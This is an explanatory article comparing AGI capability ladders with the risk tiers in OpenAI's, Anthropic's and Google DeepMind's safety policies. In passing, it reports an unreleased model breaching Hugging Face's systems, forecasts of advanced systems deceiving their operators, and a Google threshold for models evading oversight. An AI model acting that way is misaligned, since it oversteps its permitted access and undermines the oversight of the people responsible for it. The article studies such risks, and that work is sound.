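# AGI capability ladders and risk tiers in AI developers' safety policies

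## Two kinds of scale for AI models

AI companies and researchers grade AI models on two kinds of scale. A capability ladder is an ordered set of levels describing how capable and general an AI system is, usually with artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the main milestone. A risk tier is a level in a company's safety policy, defined for one kind of danger, such as help with making biological weapons. The company commits to assessing a model more closely or protecting it better once it reaches that level.

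Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a ladder of AI capability in November 2023, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They call a system "Competent AGI" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They thought such a system might bring rapid social change, but the label carries no duties for developers, such as testing a model or delaying its release.

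"Critical" in cybersecurity, by contrast, is a threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Roughly, it applies to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human guidance. The policy requires safeguards for such a model while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

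On 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed there. By then it had spent several weeks holding back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its *Safety overview* (2026). The judgement rested on Astra's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, not on whether it could draft a contract or teach chemistry as well as the median professional.

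### Basic terms

AGI broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but definitions differ widely. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", whereas Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots of that year were already AGIs because they could do so many tasks. Morris and colleagues compared nine such definitions and placed these two definitions three levels apart on their own ladder. A forecast that AGI is two years away therefore means little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks, and they judge what a system can do, even if nobody has deployed it yet.

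A frontier model is one at or near the highest current level of general ability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the term relative to the company's own models, as a general-purpose model whose abilities to reason and act come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. Under that definition, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model once Google develops more capable ones.

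Developers use capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. Some are automated sets of problems, and in others experts work with the model against a realistic target. OpenAI used both kinds on Astra. A safety policy has to allow for what a determined person could get out of a model, so evaluators try to measure the model's best performance, which may be well above what an ordinary user sees. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, also counted what a model could do after further work on it that cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

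Evaluators also need to know which abilities to look for. They work this out from a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to a particular harm, through whom and by what steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) briefly describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". In one common threat model, a person with basic technical training wants to make a known biological weapon but lacks the expertise, and the AI model supplies it. Google uses threat models to set its thresholds. Its staff identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then work out the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in each of those ways.

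Uplift is the amount by which a model raises someone's ability to do something harmful, compared with a stated baseline, so it depends heavily on the baseline chosen. For its lower biological and chemical threshold, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. In 2023, Anthropic used search engines and textbooks as its baseline. It excluded other companies' language models because each company could otherwise excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic also accepted that a model could move down a level without changing if society's defences against biological or cyber attack improved.

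A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. They need guarding because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere and, according to Google DeepMind (2024), may be able to remove its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access and protecting the weights themselves. Anthropic's first policy separated the dangers of using a model from the dangers of possessing one, such as theft or the model's escape during internal work. Safety policies still tend to treat security and deployment as separate problems.

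A designation is a developer's statement that a model has reached a risk tier, or that the developer is treating the model as if it had. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is an example.

### The founding documents

Four documents from an eight-month period set the pattern for both kinds of scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. In November, the Levels of AGI paper graded systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, graded models from low to critical in each of four areas of risk and limited release and further development at the upper grades. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024)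 announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. That policy is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

The Levels of AGI paper is the only ladder among the four documents. The three policies are closely related. Anthropic wrote its policy in the spirit of a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing organisation ARC Evals were developing. OpenAI credited others for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, and Dragan and colleagues likewise placed their framework within an "emerging approach". All three policies are promises by companies about their own conduct, and Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary.

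Allan Dafoe is an author of both the Levels of AGI paper and Google DeepMind's announcement of its safety policy. "Levels of AGI" also discusses Anthropic's policy, which came out while the paper was being written. It suggests that a future test for AGI could include items matched to the abilities Anthropic was watching for, so that points on the ladder would correspond to particular risks and precautions. Morris and colleagues did not build this link, and the two scales remained separate.

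The companies have revised their policies repeatedly. Google reached version 3.1 in April 2026 and Anthropic version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that by August 2026 the company was rewriting it, its models were nearing or reaching the Critical thresholds, and one of them had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The ladder has a successor of sorts in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers propose a taxonomy of human cognition to make the measurement of progress more empirical.

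### Driving automation and biosafety

Morris and colleagues used driving automation as a precedent. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, issued a taxonomy in January 2014 with six levels, from no automation to full automation. The most important step is from level 2, where the human driver still performs part of the driving task, to level 3, where the automated system performs all of it. SAE International's summary of the standard, *Automated Driving* (2014), describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". SAE International (2021), the edition that Morris and colleagues cite, keeps description as a guiding principle. SAE International hoped the standard would help lawmakers settle questions of scope. If a legislature makes a rule for level 3 cars, the legislature decides what the rule requires, and the level only identifies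 which cars it covers.

Morris and colleagues wanted a similar shared vocabulary for AI, so that people could discuss progress and policy without first arguing about what AGI is. They numbered their levels from 0 to 5, as SAE does, but the two scales measure different things. SAE's levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work of driving, so a car does not rise on the scale by driving more skilfully. The Levels of AGI rank skill directly, by comparison with people. The same paper includes a second scale that is closer to SAE's, with six Levels of Autonomy that run from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent". Morris and colleagues kept autonomy separate because the people who deploy a very able system may still choose to use it as a simple tool.

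The paper intends each level to come with a set of identified risks and gives a few examples, such as job displacement once systems perform at an expert level across most tasks. These are forecasts about the world at a given level of ability. The paper advises developers to deploy systems carefully but does not set out measures they must take.

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on biosafety levels, the US government standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Each biosafety level specifies the precautions a laboratory must have in place before anyone works with a pathogen assigned to that level. In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic similarly defined an ASL primarily as a set of safety measures, though it acknowledged that people would also find it convenient to speak of "an ASL-3 model". It dropped this looser usage in October 2024. Each ASL adds measures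 to those of the level below. The first policy listed these measures beside the abilities that required them, with separate requirements for storing a model's weights and for letting people use it.

Anthropic pointed out that the comparison fails at the higher levels. The highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, so the people writing the standards could study them. The higher ASLs concerned systems that nobody had built. Anthropic compared defining them to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined only the nearer levels and promised to define each further one before training models that would come close to needing it.

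OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose other names for their tiers but still pair a stated ability with a stated response. OpenAI reduced its four tiers to the present two, High and Critical, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". SAE had explicitly said that its own levels do not carry commitments of this kind.

The two kinds of scale also count ability differently. A system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks to earn a general rating on the Levels of AGI, whereas a single dangerous skill is enough to reach a risk tier. OpenAI said in 2023 that its commitments would take effect when any one category of risk rose, because abilities in different fields may improve at different rates. The policies also have no tiers for most of the abilities a ladder measures, such as essay writing and ordinary arithmetic. They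 focus on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first policy set nearly the same threshold.

The two kinds of scale also differ in who assigns the ratings. Morris and colleagues estimated where the systems of 2023 fell on their ladder, but acknowledged that an unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tests, which they did not supply. Anyone can apply their definitions and disagree with the result. With risk tiers, the developer officially decides where a model falls. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

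| | Capability ladder | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To compare systems and describe progress toward AGI | To show when a model needs closer assessment or stronger safeguards |
| Object graded | A system's performance relative to people, and its breadth | A model's ability to cause or assist a particular harm |
| Scope | Most non-physical tasks, for a general rating | One kind of danger at a time |
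| Number of levels | Six in the Levels of AGI, from 0 to 5 | Two for each tracked danger at OpenAI; the number varies by danger at Google |
| Who decides | Anyone who applies the definitions | The developer, through its own procedures |
| What follows from crossing a line | Nothing automatic | Assessment or safeguards; at OpenAI's Critical level, a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

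## How ladders toward AGI are built

Anyone who builds a ladder toward AGI has to decide which tasks count, which people a machine must match, and how many of the tasks it must master. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a large group of researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, have each proposed a scheme. The schemes differ on these questions and leave some unanswered.

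### The Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the Levels of AGI paper, draws six principles from the nine definitions it compares. The principles define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. They require skill as well as breadth, so a chatbot that will attempt any mathematics problem but often gets the answer wrong is not yet general enough. The tasks are cognitive and include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI.

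Under the remaining principles, a system qualifies as AGI once it has shown that it can do the work, even if it hasn't been deployed. If deployment were required, a law or public resistance could prevent a system from counting as AGI. Tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even when such tests are harder to automate and mark. Morris and colleagues also want a series of levels, because a single threshold would show little about progress toward AGI.

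"Levels of AGI" sorts AI systems in a grid with a row for each level of performance and two columns for generality, narrow and general. A narrow system does one clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
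| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
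| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this cell is artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso" but renamed it "Exceptional" in their September 2025 revision. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also uses "Exceptional". The revision kept the model ratings from September 2023, so "Emerging AGI" is a judgement about the chatbots of that year.

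In the table, "skilled" means having the skill that a given task requires. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing, for instance, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. If the tasks include translating Japanese and preparing tax returns, a Competent AGI must match the median translator and the median tax preparer. Hardly anyone could do that across most cognitive tasks, so the standard requires a much wider range of skills than an ordinary person has.

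*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, equates AGI with Competent AGI but describes it as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, in a system roughly as intelligent as a single human. Leaving out "skilled" makes the same level sound much easier to reach. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who helped create the original ladder, also worked on this report.

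A system's general rating depends on the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. According to Morris and colleagues, the leading language models in 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Level 1. To reach Level 2, a model would have to perform at the median of skilled adults on a much broader set of tasks, so getting better at essays alone would not raise its rating. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model's levels on different tasks in its documentation, because a single rating doesn't show how they vary.

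A critic can refute a claim to a level fairly easily, by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Confirming a claim is harder. Morris and colleagues imagine a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, and a system would earn a level by passing enough of them. They decline to set the required share at a figure such as 90%. In one sentence they ask for "the majority" of the tasks, but soon afterwards they expect the share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. The threshold could therefore be anything from just over half to nearly all, and two careful readers could put the same model on different levels.

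"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools. It suggests that the answer on tools may vary by task. For a self-driving car, the useful comparison may be a driver with modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

Another difficulty is that a system's level can depend partly on its users' skill. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but adds that it may be only Competent in practice, since many users cannot write prompts that bring out its best work.

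*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the two columns in 2025 for making generality all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of generality based on the breadth of tasks an AI agent has mastered. The objection matters in practice because a model that becomes expert in a dozen professions but stays weak at most other tasks does not move in the general column, although its effect on those professions could be large.

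### How the levels relate to risk

Morris and colleagues also intended the ladder to help assess risk, since they expected the kind of danger to change from level to level. They thought most risks below Expert AGI would come from what people do with AI, whether by accident or out of malice. They expected Expert AGI to disrupt the economy but reduce the risk of systems getting tasks wrong. They associated the most extreme risks with Exceptional AGI and ASI, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They also thought the speed of progress through the levels mattered, because regulation and diplomacy might not keep up.

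Morris and colleagues thought that risk depends on more than a model's capability level. The interface, the task, the setting and the user also affect what can go wrong, and designers choose most of these. They therefore defined separate Levels of Autonomy. When someone uses a language model as a "consultant" to summarise documents, their example risks include over-trust and targeted manipulation. When a model works as a fully autonomous agent, the examples include misalignment and the concentration of power. People don't have to allow a system more autonomy because it is more capable. For example, Morris and colleagues point out that even in a world of fully self-driving cars, an examiner may want a learner to drive an ordinary one.

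The order in which a model acquires skills also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that strong chemical engineering skills may be dangerous in a model with weak ethical reasoning. Two models with the same general rating could differ in this respect, and the rating would not show it. Morris and colleagues also lean toward including dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in an AGI benchmark and testing them in isolation, because most such abilities have good uses as well as bad ones. They acknowledge that a public test could help malicious people train models for those abilities.

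Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous agents to become likely only at Exceptional AGI or ASI, a forecast that already looks doubtful. Genewein and colleagues describe AI runs that autonomously found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, yet they consider current models not general enough to be Competent AGI. Such runs fall short of full autonomy as Morris and colleagues define it, which includes knowing when to consult a human, but in software at least, models' autonomy has advanced well ahead of their general level.

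### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's ladder became public through the press. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the company showed employees a scale of five levels on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of the document that Bloomberg reproduced:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
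3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

Quartz reported that a Reasoner would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no access to tools, and that an Agent would act for a user over several days. OpenAI placed itself at the first level in July 2024 and thought it was close to the second.

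None of the five stages is labelled AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, stressed this in Fortune because OpenAI's founding mission concerns AGI. A system that could do the work of a whole organization would probably qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter definition, but a system at a lower stage might too. Morris and colleagues place that definition at Exceptional AGI on their own ladder.

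OpenAI's ladder changes the job at each step, whereas a ladder of percentiles keeps the tasks the same and raises the standard, so the two require different evidence. To show that a model is an Agent, a developer would demonstrate it doing several days of useful work on someone's behalf, and wouldn't need to test a large sample of skilled adults. Investors and staff can understand such a demonstration immediately, which may be why OpenAI chose this format. It planned to share the scale with people outside the company.

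The drawback is that one impressive example can seem enough to show that a system has reached a level. The reported definitions do not specify how many kinds of work an Agent must handle, how often it must succeed, or how much help counts as aiding invention. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. On a generous reading, the first result is an Agent's work and the second an Innovator's. Neither result alone would raise a model's general rating on the Levels of AGI, because each concerns a small part of the range of cognitive tasks.

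A system need not gain the roles in order. AlphaFold has advanced biology but cannot hold a conversation, so it arguably fits OpenAI's description of Innovators but not of Chatbots. OpenAI presumably had in mind a single general system that gains each role in turn, but the published wording does not say so. The stages also combine skill with independence, which Morris and colleagues separated. A system would remain a Reasoner, however well it solved problems, if its owner never allowed it to act alone.

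### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced levels with a percentage. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and a system that scores 100% meets that definition. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over decades by giving people many different tests and using statistics to find which scores tend to rise and fall together.

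The score covers ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to understanding documents | 6 | 10 |
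| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
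| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The first announcement, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, gave GPT-5 58%, a point more than the paper now gives.

Each domain is divided into smaller parts, each with its own weight, so readers can see exactly what would raise a score. GPT-5 earned none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up answers. One sample question asks for Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. If GPT-5 stopped inventing things and improved in no other way, it would score 61%. Planning is worth only 1 point, the same as recognising letters and words. GPT-5's largest gap is in storing memories, which includes tasks such as summarising the end of a novel draft that a user showed it the day before.

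Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often use a model's strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a very long record of past work each time, and a model that recalls facts badly can search for them. The results may look like general ability, but rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

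The AGI Score also has a ceiling in every domain. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, where the questions go up to calculus, so a model that proves new theorems would score no higher in that domain. The ceiling is reasonable in a test of whether AI has the breadth of an educated adult, but it means the score can't reflect further progress in domains where a model already has full marks.

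Hendrycks and colleagues specify more of the tasks than the Levels of AGI does, but they leave much to the person doing the marking. They supply descriptions and sample questions instead of a fixed dataset, and they expect different people to publish different estimates for the same model. They reason that developers can train a model to pass a fixed test without giving it the underlying ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines how to judge claims about AGI, credits the scheme with settling its ten domains in advance, so that a system cannot pass on a favourable selection of domains. It also notes that people still use discretion when they adapt human tests to machines, set the weights and certify the result.

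The "well-educated adult" is not a measured population either. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, which is far more than a college degree implies. They concede that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging because a high score in one domain can hide a total lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly warned that a model could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and be seriously impaired. They advise publishing all ten scores with the total.

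Hendrycks and colleagues define dangerous abilities separately, without reference to the AGI Score. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The researchers say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

The 57% AGI Score is GPT-5's, and models have clearly improved a great deal since then. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162. No formula converts the index into an AGI Score, though, and the progress may have come largely in domains where GPT-5 already had full marks.

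### Google DeepMind's measurement work in 2026

In March 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed the gap left by the Levels of AGI. They argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing tests, including the AGI Score, do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Their taxonomy has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

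Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

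The result is a profile without a named level. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and, according to the paper, will probably struggle with some real-world work. One above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that. Their sample represents the general adult population, unlike the one in Levels of AGI. A system's legal knowledge, for example, would be compared with that of all adults, most of whom know little law, rather than that of lawyers. The same model could therefore rank much higher on the new scale in specialist subjects.

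The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems because many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find the largest gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it also launched a contest for building evaluations on Kaggle, its data science competition platform. Other choices remain open, including how to combine many task results into one score per faculty and when to allow tools. For example, a system that can search the web may answer history questions perfectly without remembering any history.

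*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures the unevenness in ability that a single AGI level conceals. Its first author, Meredith Ringel Morris, was also first author of *Levels of AGI*. The paper treats an AGI level as the floor of a system's general ability, with spikes of greater skill above it. To calculate its "jaggedness index", the paper subtracts the average human score from the model's score on each task and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores. It caps extreme values, typically at three standard deviations either way. The index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks, so a model that performs equally well relative to people on every task scores zero.

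The paper's worked example uses two tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both, and the index fell to 0.91. The example is only meant to illustrate the method, but it also shows how easily the choice of comparison group affects the index. The human mathematics scores come from a group the paper describes as expert and the puzzle scores from people in general, so the two distances are measured from different baselines.

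Morris, Altman and colleagues observe that developers use their safety policies to look for spikes in dangerous abilities, but say a rising floor is also worth watching. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and domain knowledge. They suspect that broad improvement makes dangerous spikes more likely, and call for research to test this hypothesis.

Genewein and colleagues raised the standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI), the top of the ladder. In the Levels of AGI, an ASI outperforms every individual human. In *From AGI to ASI*, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because the standard would otherwise keep shifting as better tools made people more capable.

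Legg has also described a shorter ladder, which runs from "minimal AGI" through "full AGI" to superintelligence. According to an interview reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. To qualify as minimal AGI, Legg proposes, a system must pass every typical task, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weakness. Because failing one typical task disqualifies a system, the test avoids having to define "most". Someone must still decide which tasks are typical, and how skilled and persistent the teams must be before their failure to find a weakness counts as evidence.

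## How risk tiers in safety policies are built

To build a risk tier, a company starts with a harm it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause it. Google's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) describes the whole sequence, from choosing the harm to deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic follow similar steps but set different thresholds and attach different duties to them.

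### From a harm to a threshold

Google first lists risks its models could pose and picks out those that might be significant or severe. It currently covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research combined with misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). It gives no figure for "severe", so a reader can't tell whether an attack that killed 500 people would count.

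Staff then describe the paths to each harm. In biology, a path has several stages, and an attacker can fail at any of them. OpenAI divides the path into five stages for its tests: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model that helps only with ideation leaves the laboratory work as hard as before. Google bases its thresholds on the minimum abilities needed for the whole path, because higher thresholds would miss weaker models that could still cause the harm.

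A model reaches Google's CBRN Critical Capability Level (CCL) if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines the likelihood of an attack with its size. For example, if an attack would kill 100,000 people, a model that raised its yearly chance by one percentage point would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. Google publishes no such number for its threshold, so outsiders cannot work out exactly where the threshold lies.

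The cybersecurity CCL has the same form but doesn't specify an attacker. It applies to a model that gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add severe expected harm. The manipulation CCL applies to a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. Google labels this threshold "exploratory" because research on the danger is at an early stage.

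In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. The CBRN TCL covers the same low- to medium-resourced actors as the CCL, but less destructive attacks. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it runs in. Cybersecurity and manipulation have no TCLs so far.

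### Early warnings

Google assesses a new frontier model against these thresholds before first releasing it outside the company. It mainly uses "early warning evaluations", which test for the threats that staff identified earlier. Evaluators give the model suitable tools and extra computing power to bring out its best performance.

Google repeats the full assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risk, rather than for every version. Staff check for such abilities after further training, using general benchmarks among other evidence. General capability therefore helps Google decide when to reassess a model, while the early warning evaluations provide the most direct evidence that the model has reached a threshold.

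Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level (CCL) because a model might cross the CCL between two assessments. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff and, where needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, but it also means that Google can change its own warning criteria after a model has met them.

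Google may skip the assessment for small releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers would accept the risk even assuming the model had reached a threshold.

### Safeguards and security levels

Google divides safeguards into security measures, which protect a model's weights, and deployment measures, which prevent misuse or misaligned behaviour when people use the model. For security, it uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, with higher levels meant to stop more capable attackers.

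| Google threshold | Recommended security level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN CCL | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cybersecurity CCL | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Manipulation CCL | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
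| AI research CCLs | 3 or 4 | A thief could use the model to build still more powerful ones |

Level 2+ is Google's own addition. It builds on RAND's Level 2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Examples include background checks, staff who hunt for intruders, and round-the-clock incident response.

The recommended security level depends on the potential damage, who might steal the model, how well society could cope afterwards, and how much the security would slow innovation. The cybersecurity row is the most debatable, because Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model yet recommends a level aimed at weaker attackers. Google addresses all these recommendations to the whole industry and thinks they would have little social value if only some developers followed them.

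Deployment measures are less uniform. They include refusal training, monitoring, user verification and fixes for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Google develops measures for the danger in question, tests them and estimates the risk that remains with them in place.

For a model at a CCL, Google must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risk is now acceptable, which outsiders or reviewers could assess. A model that has reached only a TCL needs the estimate of residual risk but no safety case. Either way, Google's internal reviewers must approve the result before an external release, and staff may revise it later if monitoring or an incident provides new evidence.

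### Rules for accepting the remaining risk

If a model is below every threshold, Google treats its severe and significant risks as acceptable. A model at a misuse threshold must meet a condition on deployment and another on security.

Google applies the deployment condition only to external releases, arguing that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. The condition would not cover a case like the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. For such a case, Google would have to rely on its TCL for stealth and situational awareness or its AI research thresholds, which cover high-risk internal use.

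Google can satisfy the security condition without reaching the recommended level. It can instead judge that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or conclude that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Other companies' models also affect the deployment condition. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since an attacker could use the rival's model instead. But when several companies reason this way, each can justify its release by pointing to the others while the total risk stays high, which is why Anthropic left rivals' models out of its baseline in 2023.

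All three companies now allow arguments about marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to what already exists, but they attach different conditions:

| Company | Conditions for relying on other developers' models |
|---|---|
| Google | None specific; the comparison is one factor in the estimate of residual risk |
| OpenAI | Confirm the rival's release rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep safeguards stronger than the rival's |
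| Anthropic | If the argument plays a major role, analyse competitors in a published report and obtain approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees parts of the policy |

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small. OpenAI's conditions are the most restrictive as written, because they bar OpenAI from matching a careless rival's safeguards.

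Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It considers deployment measures adequate once they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". Because it sets no number for that level, two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release a model.

### OpenAI's criteria and thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a stricter test for which dangers to include. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

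- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's abilities to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Evaluators can test for abilities that closely follow the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** People could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools from around 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

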